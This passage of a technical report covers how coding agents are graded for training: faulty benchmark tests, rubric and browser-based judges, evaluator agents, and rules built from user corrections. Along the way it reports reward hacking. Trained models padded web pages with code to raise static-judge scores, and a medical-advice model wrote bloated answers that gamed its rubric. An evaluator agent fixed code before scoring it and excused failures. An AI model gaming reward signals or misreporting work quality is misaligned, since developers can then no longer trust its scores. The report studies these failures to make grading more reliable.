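| 10% | 50% | 67% | 51% |
| 50% | 90% | 95% | 90% |

When a model rarely succeeds, nearly all the improvement comes from reducing false positives (wrong attempts that pass the tests), because most of its attempts are wrong.

Training can still improve a model when half of the rewarded attempts are wrong, though more slowly than with perfect tests. Many training methods compare each attempt's reward with the average for the same task, which is 0.18 in the example with 100 correct attempts. Correct attempts score on average 0.72 above that figure and wrong ones 0.08 below it, so training still shifts the model towards correct work.

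This result assumes that errors are random, but test errors usually aren't. A test tends to give the same result each time the code behaves the same way. In the shop's task, the module that never retries passes every time and the module with the idempotency key fails every time, so training would steadily push the model from the second towards the first. A low average error rate over thousands of tasks can hide many tasks like this. If every attempt at a task fails, none scores above the average, and the model learns nothing from the computing time used on that task.

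Real error rates can be well above 10%. *TestJack* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) audited 4,487 attempts that had passed the tests of five coding benchmarks. For each attempt, an agent looked for requirements in the instruction that the code might break and wrote tests for them. A new test counted only if the benchmark's reference solution passed it, the attempt failed it, and a second agent agreed that the instruction required the behaviour being tested. By this standard, 1,545 of the passing attempts (34.4%) broke a requirement.

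Their counts also allow a rough estimate of α. Another 4,375 attempts failed the original tests. If all of those were wrong, there were 5,920 wrong attempts in total, and the original tests passed 1,545 of them, or 26%. The true figure would be higher if some of the failed attempts were right or if the audit missed faults, and lower if the auditing agents flagged good code.

In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) strengthened the tests in SWE-bench Verified and rejected 19.78% of 11,041 patches that had passed the original tests. Some of the rejected patches could be correct, because the new tests were written before anyone had seen the patches, and Yao and colleagues warn that such tests may require accidental details of the reference solution.

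### Tests that demand unstated details

Tests from pull requests are often too strong because developers write them to confirm one fix. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reported an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task. They found serious faults in the tests or the description of 59.4% of the tasks, even though three experts had screened every task when OpenAI created the benchmark.

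In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required specific implementation details. For example, one task is to make a Python diagramming tool read type hints. Its tests import a function called get_annotation, which the issue never mentions, so a working solution without that name fails before any test runs. In another 18.8%, the tests checked behavior that the description left out. For example, one pull request fixed three faults in a mathematical function called nthroot_mod, and the tests check all three, but the task describes only one.

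OpenAI picked these 138 tasks because o3, a strong model, kept failing them, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. The 82 faulty tasks make up about 16% of the benchmark's 500, and there may be more among the tasks that o3 solved.

*Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) used two models from different companies to read each task's instruction and tests and judge whether every reasonable fix by a competent developer would pass. A task counted as overspecified if both models expected some reasonable fixes to fail. This method flagged 23% of SWE-bench Verified and 35% of the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor. On Verified, the 30 best public submissions solved an average of 31% of the flagged tasks and 88% of the others.

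That difference doesn't prove that the tests are unfair, since the judges might be flagging hard tasks. Aggarwal and Hu therefore had a model loosen the tests and reran 2,186 failed patches. On flagged tasks, 61% passed. When they forced the same loosening on tasks that neither judge had flagged, 29% passed, so looser tests let some patches through even when the original tests were fair. The comparison supports the judges' flags, but it doesn't show that 61% of the failed patches were correct.

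The judges also caught 89% of the tasks known to be overspecified and wrongly flagged 4% of those known to be fair. But at least 90% of the top submissions had solved each of these fair tasks. The judges could wrongly flag hard, fair tasks more often, and a developer would least want to lose those.

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, October 2026), an audit of SWE-bench Pro, repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks, many of them for faults in the grading set-up. In 141 tasks, the main fault was that the tests required behaviour, names or files that the instruction never stated. Engineers repaired 119 of these, mostly by adding a short statement of the missing value, name or order to the instruction. They discarded the other 22, typically because the tests depended on how the reference solution happened to work, and stating that would have given the solution away.

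Agents also leave out names that their specifications gave them. In *FeatureArc* (2026), where agents build features in stages, hidden tests sometimes failed to compile because they used a name missing from the agent's code. Of these missing names, 44.1% were in the current stage's specification and 30.5% were in an earlier stage's. An import error alone therefore doesn't show whether the test or the agent is at fault.

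### When an unstated requirement is fair

*Relic* (2026) proposes that a benchmark may hide its test cases but not its requirements. If the instructions call for a program that reads JSON and CSV files, two common data formats, the tests may use a JSON file the agent has never seen, but they must not require support for YAML, a third format.

This rule needs a qualification when tests are used as a training reward. The retry instruction never mentions charging only once, but a good agent should learn from the payment logs why that matters. If a developer removed every task with an unstated requirement, the model would get little practice at inferring requirements, which Liu and colleagues found agents already do badly. A fairer standard is whether the agent could have found the requirement in the material it received. By that standard, a test can fairly require charging only once if the task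 includes the logs, but it can't fairly require the name find_earlier_charge.

Judges need more than the instruction and the tests to apply the standard, but Aggarwal and Hu's judges saw only those. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, a later audit of SWE-bench Pro, the investigating agents could also search the project and run its code. This helped them tell which unstated requirements could be inferred from nearby code and which nobody could have guessed. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its earlier recommendation to use the benchmark.

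### Filtering tasks before training

In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen team tries to remove bad tasks before they can affect training. An agent inspects each task by reading files, running commands and studying the tests, then judges whether the instruction is clear enough to work from and whether the tests match it. Some instructions are unclear because they are only a few words long or refer to a private chat. Some tests check something unrelated to the instruction, or require a spelling mistake from the original program.

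The team compared the agent's answers with human labels using F1, which combines precision (the share of the agent's positive answers that are right) with recall (the share of actual positives it finds). Across five versions of the agent, F1 was 91% to 95% for clarity but 75% to 81% for the match between tests and instruction. Judging the match is harder because the agent has to work out from the code what the tests check.

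The best version for that question was given worked examples and the reference fix, and reached 76% precision and 87% recall. If a positive answer means that the tests match, as the label's name suggests, about a quarter of the tasks it approved on this question had mismatched tests. The filter improves the pool of tasks, but a developer can't assume that every task that passes is sound.

The team also sorted tasks by how often one of its models solved them. Bad tasks made up a much larger share of those the model never solved than of those it solved often. Developers might mistake the bad tasks for the most difficult ones and keep trying them, although no amount of skill would earn the reward.

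Some unsolved tasks are simply hard. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) accepts a specification only if three models from different families all find it sufficient for the hidden tests. Its 4,404 accepted specifications include 575 that reviewers judged adequate even though no blind attempt had solved the task. The reviewers had seen the hidden tests, which may have made the specifications look clearer than they were.

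*ProbeAgent* (2026) offers weaker evidence on this point. Every tested agent failed in nine of its environments, and all nine environments accepted their reference solutions. That shows the tasks are possible, but it doesn't show that the tests are sound, since the get_annotation tests accept their reference solution too. When the researchers checked 20 environments by hand, six had a wrong expected value or an output format that the instruction left ambiguous.

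Training on filtered tasks gave the Qwen team's model better results on SWE-bench Pro and on a multilingual benchmark, and similar results on SWE-bench Verified. This supports filtering, but it is one comparison on one internal model. It also doesn't show how much of the gain came from more accurate rewards and how much from training less on tasks the model couldn't solve. Removing an equal number of unsolved tasks at random would help separate these effects. The benchmarks have faulty tests too, which makes small gains hard to interpret.

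### What maintainers would merge

Even when the tests match the instruction, code that passes them may not be good enough to use. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, had four maintainers from three projects in SWE-bench Verified review 296 changes written by five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. The maintainers decided whether they would merge each change, without knowing whether a person or a model had written it.

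The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68%. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by this baseline, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate would score 50%. Even after this adjustment, maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests. The models' scores were on average 24 percentage points lower under maintainer review than under the tests.

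Some of the rejected changes didn't solve the problem or broke other code, so the tests had given false positives. Others worked but were too long or didn't meet the project's standards. A reward of 0 or 1 from tests is the same for untidy code that passes as for clean code that passes, so it doesn't train a model to favor the clean version.

The study doesn't show that models can't write acceptable code. Each model had one attempt and couldn't respond to a reviewer, whereas a human programmer normally could. The newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and later models may do better. The maintainers also worked without the automatic checks they normally use.

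METR found little sign of tests that are too strong. Maintainers reviewed changes that had failed the tests for 27 issues, and they would have merged a rejected change for only one of those issues. OpenAI's 59.4% is compatible with this result because OpenAI looked only at tasks that a strong model kept failing. A strong model solves most fair tasks, so bad tests cause a larger share of its failures than of a weaker model's. METR's sample was also small, and its reviewers could have turned down working changes for their style, which would hide some false negatives.

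This is another reason to keep revising a test suite as the model improves, besides the risk that the model learns to exploit weak tests.

### A checklist for accepting a test suite

Before using a test suite as a reward, a developer can go through these steps:

1. Run the suite several times on the unchanged code and on the reference solution. Read why the unchanged code fails, and don't accept a missing name or a broken installation as the reason. *SWE-sweep* (2026) also runs all of a project's existing tests on the reference fix and drops the task if any fail.
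2. Check that the tests run the program and judge what it does, not how its source code looks.
3. List everything the tests require. For each item, find the sentence in the instruction or the evidence in the project that would lead an agent to it.
4. Imagine giving the instruction to five competent developers who haven't seen the tests, as *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) suggests. If the tests would reject most of their solutions, the task is faulty.
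5. Get at least one right solution that works differently from the reference. Dan and colleagues had a second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the reference solution, write one from each revised instruction. They kept the revision only if that solution passed.
6. Run several plausible wrong solutions, including one that does as little as possible. Dan and colleagues discarded a task whose tests covered only the error cases of a new cache, a store for recently used data, because a cache that never stored anything would have passed.
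7. Estimate both error rates from a sample of graded attempts, then work out what share of rewarded attempts would be right at the model's current success rate. Repeat this as the model improves.
8. Set aside tasks that no attempt solves until somebody has checked whether they are hard or faulty.
9. If the instruction leaves out something essential, add it. If adding it would give away the solution, change the test or drop the task. After loosening a test, run the wrong solutions again.

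The shop's task fails the first step because the old code fails only on the missing name. A better suite would run the whole checkout without importing any particular function, and would include a connection that fails before any money moves. The module that never retries would fail this suite, because it loses an order that a second try would have saved. The imitation payment service would also need to support both idempotency keys and lookups of earlier payments. Otherwise the new tests would still reject one of the two correct designs.

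## Grading what tests cannot measure: rubrics and evaluator agents

A test can show that the shop's retry module leaves one charge after a lost reply, but it can't easily show that the change is no bigger than necessary, that a colleague could follow the code, or that the checkout page shows a waiting customer what is happening. METR's maintainers rejected some working changes over qualities like these. To score them, a developer can write a rubric, a weighted list of criteria, and have a judge model mark the work against it.

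### From a goal to a score

Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents*, have one model write the rubric and another apply it:

1. An agent receives a software issue and the project as it stood before the fix. It can search files and run commands, but it can't see the hidden tests or the reference fix.
2. It writes short criteria in four groups: whether the edits are small and in the right place, whether they do what the issue asks, whether they avoid cheating and needless changes, and whether the code should behave properly when it runs.
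3. It gives each criterion a weight of 1 (nice to have), 2 (important) or 3 (must have).
4. A judge model reads the issue, the criteria and a candidate patch. It marks each criterion 1 if the patch meets it and 0 if not, without running any code.
5. The score is the weighted average of the marks:

S = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ) ÷ (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

Here wᵢ is the weight of criterion i and sᵢ is its mark, so S runs from 0 to 1.

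The agent explores the project before writing criteria because an issue rarely identifies the code at fault. For one task, a model that had read only the issue wrote a criterion requiring a change to the file that generates a certain kind of HTML. After searching the project, it instead required a change to the class KeyboardTransform in transforms.py. The judge sees only the patch, so it can easily check the second criterion but has to guess whether the patch meets the first. When Raghavendra and colleagues removed the agent's access to the project, the share of tasks solved in their main experiment fell by 4.0 percentage points with one coding model and 1.4 with another.

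A precise criterion can also be too strict, like the tests that required a function called get_annotation. A correct fix in a different class would fail the KeyboardTransform item. Gerek, Zahorulko and colleagues (2026) told their rubric writer to include only criteria that any correct solution could meet, in *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents*. Even so, the human-written reference fixes averaged 0.814, and 47 of the 500 scored below 0.5. They lost the most points on criteria about where and how widely to edit. Some of the lost points may reflect flaws in the reference fixes or mistakes by the judge, but a developer should not expect correct work to score 1.

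### How well rubric scores pick working code

Raghavendra and colleagues had two coding models attempt each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified 16 times. They then used various methods to choose one attempt per task and ran the hidden tests on it. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved.

| How they chose the attempt | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 22.6 | 39.6 |
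| Most similar to the other attempts | 33.2 | 47.6 |
| Judge model without a rubric | 37.1 | 50.2 |
| Tests written by an agent | 33.6 | 49.0 |
| Similarity to a fix written by an agent | 35.0 | 49.6 |
| Rubric | 40.6 | 54.2 |
| The hidden tests themselves (upper limit) | 51.4 | 65.6 |

The rubric beat the next best method with both models, by 3.5 and 4.0 points, but the advantage is modest given a sampling error of about 2.2 points on each figure. Writing a rubric cost about 25 cents, roughly half as much as writing tests, and marking a patch cost 0.3 cents.

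Gerek and colleagues, at the software company Faros AI, scored 7,291 patches from 15 systems using rubrics written by an agent. When a task had both passing and failing patches, a random passing patch outscored a random failing one 82.6% of the time on average. But 17.9% of failing patches scored at least as high as the average passing one. When the agent wrote a new rubric for the same task, a patch's score moved by about 0.11 on average, far more than when the judge rescored it under the same rubric. A developer can therefore compare two attempts under one rubric, but not a 0.8 under one rubric with a 0.7 under another.

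The gap between passing and failing patches also shrank as the systems improved, from 0.480 for the weakest to 0.062 for the strongest. Strong agents may write failing patches that look correct. Their failures may also include more good patches that unfair tests rejected, as OpenAI's audit suggests. Either way, a rubric that separates good from bad work by a weak agent may do so poorly for a strong one.

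### When a good score hides a fatal fault

In a weighted average, points for easy criteria can make up for failing the one that matters. Suppose the shop's rubric has five items, and two modules receive these marks:

| Criterion | Weight | Module A | Module B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never charges an order twice, even after a lost reply | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Tries again if the connection fails before money moves | 3 | 1 | 1 |
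| Cancels the order if the bank refuses the card | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Changes only the payments folder | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Logs every attempt | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Weighted score | | 7/10 = 0.7 | 6/10 = 0.6 |

Module A charges customers twice but still scores higher than module B, which has three lesser faults. A longer rubric makes this problem worse. If the writer adds 20 more items, each with a weight of 1, and module A meets them all, its score rises to 27/30, or 0.9.

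A gate prevents this. The developer marks some items as critical, and if any of them fails, the score is 0. Otherwise, the score is the weighted average. If both items of weight 3 are critical, module A scores 0 and module B keeps its 0.6. *KWBench* (2026), a benchmark of professional work, uses such a gate. Work that meets all the mandatory criteria but no others scores 0.40, and work that misses one scores 0, because a financial model with the wrong discount rate does harm however well it reads. The method in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) also gives 0 when two or more essential criteria are only partly met.

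Training on a weighted sum can teach a model to exploit it. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports an experiment in which a small model was trained on rubric rewards for medical advice. Its score on that kind of rubric rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on separate criteria written by physicians fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When told "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which was that the referral not be buried in text. Even before any training, editing an answer to name one more relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9.

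The researchers then sorted the same criteria into groups, without rewording them, and gave credit for a group only if every criterion in it held. The score on the physicians' criteria recovered to 34.9, while changing the weights did not help (25.3). Their full method, which also rewrites the groups and adds conditions that void them, reached 36.8, still far below the untrained model. Putting all the criteria in a single all-or-nothing group did as well on the physicians' criteria, but in about two thirds of cases every attempt at a prompt earned the same reward, so the model had nothing to learn from. Giving partial credit within each group also did about as well (36.3). The experiment is therefore good evidence against adding up criteria one by one, but not for requiring every criterion in a group to hold. It also did not involve coding.

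A gate also magnifies the judge's mistakes. If the judge wrongly fails a met criterion 5% of the time, independently for each item, then with five critical items, 23% of fully correct modules (1 − 0.95⁵) would score 0. The list of critical items should therefore be short, and they should be checked by tests wherever possible. The shop can use its lost-reply test to check whether a module charges twice, and use the judge for the rest.

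No scoring formula helps if the rubric leaves out the fatal item. Without its first row, the shop's rubric would give module A 7/7. *RubricArmor* (2026) describes cases where poor answers earned full reward under rubrics that a model had written directly from the request. A rubric writer that reads only "Add a retry module to pay again" could easily leave out that first row, which is another reason to let it read the payment logs.

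### Judging a web page without using it

Web pages need a judge more than most software does, because code can run without errors and still produce an ugly or confusing page. *The Verification Horizon*, from the Qwen team, describes a static judge that reads a page's source code and looks at screenshots of it. The team tried it on 671 web tasks, each attempted by eight models. The judge scored each item on a checklist from 0 to 10. The checklists averaged 25.9 items, of which 38% concerned what the page does and the rest its content, appearance, layout, ease of use and technical quality.

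The team compared the results with human judgments. Ranking the eight models by average score gave a rank correlation with the human ranking of 0.81 for one judge model and 0.905 for another, where 1 means the same order. The first judge ordered 24 of the 28 possible pairs of models as people did, and the second ordered 25. But in 15,698 comparisons of individual pages, the judges agreed with people only 34% to 41% of the time, and the judge with the better ranking had the lower agreement.

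Both results can be true because averaging cancels errors. A judge that picks the better of two pages only 60% of the time, with independent errors, will almost certainly favour the better model across 671 tasks. The agreement of 34% to 41% is below the 50% expected from random guessing if every comparison had a winner, so ties probably explain part of the low figure. The team doesn't explain how it counted ties.

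Somebody choosing between models can rely on the ranking, though it covers only eight models. The low agreement is a serious weakness for training, which depends on comparing individual attempts at the same task.

### Judging a web page by using it

A static judge can't click anything. Suppose the shop's new checkout page is meant to disable the "Pay" button after the first press. The judge can find code that appears to do this, but it can't find out whether a second press still sends a payment. The Qwen team therefore built an interactive judge that works in three stages:

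1. A planner model reads the checklist and a description of the page, then writes a complete list of actions, such as clicking, scrolling and filling in forms.
2. A program carries out the list in a real browser and records what happens.
3. A judge model scores frames from the recording, together with the source code, against the checklist.

In the Qwen design, the planner commits to every action before it sees any result. An agent that chose each step after seeing the last result would cost more to run, and its errors could build up, but it could respond to unexpected results. *GLM-5* (2026) describes a judge agent that works this way. It reads the code, clicks and types in the live page, and gives a verdict on each item. The ratings in the Qwen design depend heavily on what the planner decides to click. When the team also gave the planner the full evaluation checklist, the ratings of both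 models they tested rose by about 15 points, compared with a gap of roughly 40 points between the two models.

When the team used these judges as training rewards, models trained against static judges wrote more and more styling and script code, which raised their scores without making the pages better. The static judge's instructions explain much of this. They told it that "dynamic behaviors can only be verified via code", so code that looked like a working feature counted as evidence of one, and more code meant more evidence. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) expresses the general problem as a sum:

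judge's score = true quality + bias + noise

Random errors in a judge's scores average out over many attempts, but a bias towards long answers raises their scores every time, so training pushes the model to write longer ones. With the interactive judge, code that has no effect gets little reward because it doesn't change the recording. Models trained with this judge kept a stable output length and scored higher on test tasks. The judge probably doesn't prevent the length bias completely, because it still reads the source code.

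The team also used the interactive judge to pick training examples for a model under development, taking the best of four attempts each time. The model's score on an internal benchmark with human evaluation rose from 78 to 84.

A judge that operates the page can still reach the wrong verdict. *JoyFrontBench* (2026) reports that an automated judge agreed with human labels on 83.47% of 726 criteria. With about 24 criteria per problem, that is about four disagreements per problem. In a check of 300 test runs, *EvoWeb* (2026) reports 95.0% agreement where screenshots were enough to judge by, but 38.5% in the 39 runs that needed live inspection. Those 39 runs are a small sample, but they suggest that browser judges do worst on behaviour that must be checked live, which is the reason for using them. Human annotators comparing screenshots in *WebCoder* (2026) also disagreed mostly about interaction,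 such as whether a filter narrowed a list correctly.

A judge that tests the checkout through a browser would also miss a double charge that never appears on the page. It would need the mock payment service's records to catch one.

### An evaluator agent for whole projects

When an agent builds an entire program from a description, nobody has written tests for the files and functions it will create. In this case, the Qwen team uses an evaluator agent that breaks the description into a checklist of requirements, writes and runs its own tests, and reports the share of items that pass and an overall score for the project.

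To check the scores against test results, the team collected up to four attempts from various models at each of 104 tasks based on existing projects, then ran the original project's tests on every attempt. Best-pick accuracy is how often the attempt with the highest overall score also did best on those tests. The team revised the evaluator's prompt each time it noticed a recurring fault.

| Prompt | What the revision addressed | Best-pick accuracy |
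|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | The evaluator read the code and ran little or nothing | 57.9% |
| Version 2 | It tested single functions, so a program that couldn't start might score well | 63.9% |
| Version 3 | It repaired the code before scoring it, ran the project's own tests instead of writing some, or made excuses for failures | 62.4% |
| Version 4 | It read so much of the code that it lost track of what mattered | 67.4% |
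| Version 5 | No new fault; the team added long lists of forbidden commands and extra procedures | 59.6% |

Anyone who has managed reviewers would recognize these faults. When grading the retry module, an evaluator with the third fault might notice the double charge, fix it, and then give the corrected module full marks.

The team concludes that moderately detailed instructions help and very detailed ones overwhelm the model. That is plausible, but the numbers support it only weakly. The drop from version 4 to version 5 is roughly eight tasks out of about 100, and another measure, which compares the whole ranking of attempts, barely changed (0.473 and 0.471). In a separate comparison of evaluator models, what appears to be the same model with the version 4 prompt reached only 62.6%, so several points of the earlier rise may be luck. Version 4 also made fewer wrong picks than version 1, but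 they were worse on average, so the average loss didn't fall. The chosen attempt scored 0.086 below the best available one under version 1 and 0.089 below it under version 4.

The team bases its choices on the overall score because it found that this score matched the unit tests more closely than the checklist pass rate did. With the first three prompts, though, the pass rate matched them more closely.

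The best evaluator also depends on the job. Qwen 3.7 Plus picked the best attempt 67.3% of the time, compared with 54.5% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. But when the team kept every attempt that scored at least 8 out of 10, DeepSeek's selection did slightly better on the unit tests (0.611 against 0.595). Filtering training examples mostly requires keeping bad ones out, while using the score as a reward requires ranking the attempts correctly, with scores far enough apart for the model to learn from the differences.

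Filtering the training examples with the evaluator gave a small gain. A model trained on 9,139 examples that the evaluator had approved scored 23.52 on a project-building benchmark, compared with 21.61 for one trained on the same number chosen at random. Training on all 19,050 examples reached 24.75 but took more compute. The evaluator was the same model that had written the projects, which may have biased it towards its own habits.

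### Agents that write the evaluation

A developer could also ask a coding agent to design the whole evaluation, deciding what to measure and how, and writing the code. Zhou, Woo and colleagues (2026) tried this at Amazon's cloud division in *An Empirical Study of Automating Agent Evaluation*. They gave Claude Code the source code and recorded runs of 20 AI agents and asked it to write evaluations for them.

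When it planned first and then wrote the code, it produced about 12 metrics per agent, often things that are easy to count, such as response times. It also tended to write a sensible plan and then build something else. One plan was to have experts rate career advice from 1 to 5, but the code checked whether certain keywords were present. Another evaluation scored travel itineraries by counting matches with 30 action verbs, so "the museum was closed" scored as high as a detailed plan for a visit. An evaluation of the retry module could go wrong in the same way if the plan was to check that no customer pays twice but the code searched for the word "idempotency", because a comment containing that word would pass.

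Zhou and colleagues then built EvalAgent, which gives the same assistant step-by-step instructions for each stage, reusable code and current documentation for the software libraries it needs. Their main measure, Eval@1, is the share of evaluations that run at the first attempt and produce a meaningful result. These are the figures with Claude Sonnet 4.5, over 40 evaluations:

| Method | Eval@1 |
|---|---|
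| One prompt, no tools | 17.5% |
| Assistant with source code only | 60.0% |
| Assistant with source code and recorded runs | 35.0% |
| The same, planning first | 30.0% |
| EvalAgent | 65.0% |

The headline improvement, from 17.5% to 65%, is relative to the weakest method. The assistant that saw only source code came within two evaluations of EvalAgent, although Zhou and colleagues note that some of its evaluations ran on stand-in data instead of the agents' real behaviour. The comparison with the planning assistant is more informative, because that assistant differs from EvalAgent mainly in lacking the extra guidance. It wrote 6.6 times as much code as EvalAgent, and three experts preferred EvalAgent's work in 79.5% of comparisons. Nine of EvalAgent's 14 failures came from one missing function that the evaluation library expected.

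Eval@1 doesn't measure whether the verdicts are right. An evaluation can run, give different agents different scores and still reward the wrong things, so someone has to read it and check what it measures before using it.

### Checking the judge against unit tests

Rubrics and evaluator agents exist because tests miss much of what users want. But both groups that tried rubrics on code patches judged the scores by how well they agreed with tests, as did the Qwen team with its evaluator agent, so these measurements partly share the limits of tests. Suppose 100 modules pass a test suite, but 20 of them are wrong in ways the suite doesn't cover. A perfect judge would reject those 20 and appear only 80% accurate when measured against the tests, while a judge that copied the test results would appear perfect.

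The damage is greater when developers use agreement with tests to improve the judge, because each revision then makes the judge more likely to miss what the tests miss. The Qwen team chose its evaluator prompt this way. Version 3 of the prompt told the evaluator to stop excusing failures by saying that different behaviour was acceptable. Sometimes different behaviour is acceptable, but an evaluator that recognised this would be marked wrong whenever the original project's tests required the original behaviour.

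Agreement with tests is still useful as a minimum standard, because most patches that fail tests are broken, and a judge that can't tell them from passing ones is unlikely to make subtler judgments well. Once a judge meets that standard, the cases where it disagrees with the tests are more informative than the agreement rate. Raghavendra and colleagues had GPT-5 examine cases in which a patch passed the tests but scored below 0.7 on the rubric. It classed 54% of the failed criteria as useful objections and the rest as redundant, too strict or mistaken. A model from the same family had also done the rubric scoring, so people still need to check the 54% figure. In one of the cases GPT-5 examined, a plotting library crashed because it passed an empty value to code that needed a real one. The patch returned a blank box whenever that happened, which stopped the crash and passed every test but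 didn't fix the cause.

People can supply that check on a small scale. The shop could assemble 20 or 30 retry modules with known faults, including one that charges twice, one that never retries and one that has only a comment saying it charges once, along with several correct modules that use different designs. A payments engineer would label each one, and the judge would have to match those labels before anyone trusted its scores. The judge could not be relied on to approve its own test cases, since GPT-5.3-Codex passed about a quarter of its own faulty specifications. The engineer would then read a sample of new cases where the tests and the judge disagree, and a smaller sample where they agree, because a fault that both miss would otherwise surface only in a customer's complaint.

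## Turning users' corrections into metrics, rules and training

Suppose a customer has paid twice for one order, and the shop owner tells the agent, "You paid again without checking whether the first payment went through. Always look it up first." The correction is evidence of what the owner wanted, though the owner could not have written it at the start. A developer can combine many such comments into metrics for judging agents, turn this one into a rule for later tasks, or train the model on it.

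### From comments to metrics

Zhu, Cuvin and colleagues (2026), in *AutoLibra*, describe a system that derives metrics from open-ended comments:

1. A person reads an agent's trajectory and writes a comment on what the agent did well or badly. This takes less than five minutes.
2. A language model splits the comment into aspects. Each aspect links one remark to the behaviour it refers to and marks it as positive or negative.
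3. Another model groups similar behaviours into metrics. Each metric has a definition and examples of good and bad behaviour.
4. A judge model rates every trajectory on each metric as +1, −1 or not applicable.

For example, the comment "It found the logs quickly but never checked the first payment" has a positive aspect about the search and a negative one about the unchecked payment. The model might group the negative aspect with a complaint about an agent that deleted a file without checking for a backup. The resulting metric could be "checks the current state before doing something irreversible".

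AutoLibra tests whether the metrics capture what people care about by comparing the judge's ratings with the aspects of the comments. A rating matches an aspect if both concern the same behaviour and are either both positive or both negative.

coverage = aspects with a matching rating ÷ all aspects

redundancy = ratings with no matching aspect ÷ all ratings

Ratings of "not applicable" don't count. In one case, an agent had to find a recipe with chicken and quinoa. The person's comment had two aspects: the agent worked efficiently, and the recipe lacked the ingredients. The judge gave four ratings. Only the one about the ingredients matched the comment, so coverage was 1/2 and redundancy was 3/4.

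The system generates 20 sets of between 4 and 13 metrics. It picks the least redundant set among those within one percentage point of the best coverage, then searches again around that size. Coverage levelled off at 6 to 10 metrics. It reached 88% for web agents but only 60% for agents in social role-play. Coverage was less than 5% worse on comments the system had not used. People who checked samples of the models' work agreed with at least 90% of it on average at each step they reviewed, but they did not review the grouping.

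High coverage means that the metrics reflect the comments, but the comments can still omit a serious fault. If no reviewer has heard of lost replies, the shop's metrics could reach 100% coverage without ever detecting a double charge. A metric that did detect it would count as redundant, because nobody had mentioned the problem. AutoLibra is also unproven on coding agents. Zhu and colleagues tested it on web, social, collaborative and game-playing agents, and five of the researchers wrote most of the comments.

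Metrics from comments can also serve as targets. In a puzzle game, the team repeatedly rewrote an agent's prompt to raise its scores on such metrics, using comments on 6 of the 40 tasks. The agent's success rate rose by 20%, although the team had not optimised for it directly. The rate dipped in the third round because the agent had begun to overthink.

### From one correction to a rule

A metric helps whoever develops the agent, but the shop owner mainly wants this agent not to repeat its mistake. Storing the correction is not enough to prevent that. *TellOnce* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 29 preferences taken from one developer's past corrections. The models followed 31.6% of them with no reminder, 55.0% with all the rules in the prompt, and 70.1% when each rule came with a scope and a check on the agent's behaviour.

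TellOnce, the system they built, turns a correction into such a rule:

1. It decides whether the correction should last. "For this refactor only, add no dependencies" expires with the task, while "In this project, do not add new dependencies" becomes a project rule.
2. It compares the correction with the existing rules, then revises one, replaces one or adds a new one. Every change must rest on the user's own words.
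3. It decides how to check the rule. Code can check a simple requirement that always applies, such as a word limit. A judge model checks rules that depend on meaning. A clear rule with no reliable check remains as advice, and an ambiguous one stays inactive.
4. It tests the check on three to nine generated examples, including work that complies, work that violates the rule and a case where the rule doesn't apply. A separate model call labels the examples without seeing the expected answers. The check becomes active only if all the labels agree and the check itself gets every example right. TellOnce can revise a failed check up to three times.
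5. In later tasks, it selects the relevant rules and checks the agent's actions, files or final reply. It can block an action or request a revision. If it lacks the evidence to judge, it returns "unknown", which doesn't count as compliance.

The owner's correction applies only to payments, so a judge model would have to check it. The test examples might be code that looks up the first payment, code that immediately pays again, and code that repeats a product search. The model could judge all three correctly and the rule would still be too strict, because its wording forbids using an idempotency key instead of a lookup. TellOnce could ask the owner, "Is another method acceptable if it also prevents a second charge?"

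Many rules never get a check. In a test with 31 clearly specified rules, TellOnce correctly declined to check 19 because it couldn't observe the necessary evidence. Of the other 12, 8 got a check that passed all its examples.

In the main experiments, simulated users corrected the agent on some tasks and then stayed silent on new ones. The table gives the share of new questions on which GPT-5.6 Sol violated a user's preference. ClawArena tests agents on information that changes as they work, and the MemoryArena tasks are about travel planning.

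| What the agent had | ClawArena | MemoryArena |
|---|---|---|
| No memory of corrections | 100.0% | 56.2% |
| PGMem, the best rival memory system | 81.5% | 15.6% |
| All of TellOnce's rules, as text | 58.7% | 16.9% |
| Only the relevant rules, as text | 55.5% | 14.1% |
| The full system, with checks and repairs | 39.2% | 12.6% |

On ClawArena, well-written rules account for most of the improvement, and checking them removes another 16 points. Checking adds little on MemoryArena. Task scores barely changed on either benchmark.

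These figures may overstate the system's performance, because the same model, GPT-6 Luna, played the users, learned the rules, ran the checks and scored the violations. If it misread a preference the same way each time, work that followed the misreading would count as compliant. The team also compared its simulator with corrections from five real researchers. It was good at predicting when the researchers would object, but identified the preference behind the objection in only 66.8% of cases. On real coding tasks, rules learned from 60 earlier tasks raised the average quality score of first attempts from 36.4 to 38.2 with one model and from 37.0 to 38.6 with another.

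### Rules that outlive their reasons

TellOnce drops a requirement only when the user explicitly retracts it, which few users will remember to do. When its library grew from 47 to 497 rules, it selected 80.0% of the relevant rules, down from 93.3%, and 70.2% of the rules it selected were relevant, down from 84.8%.

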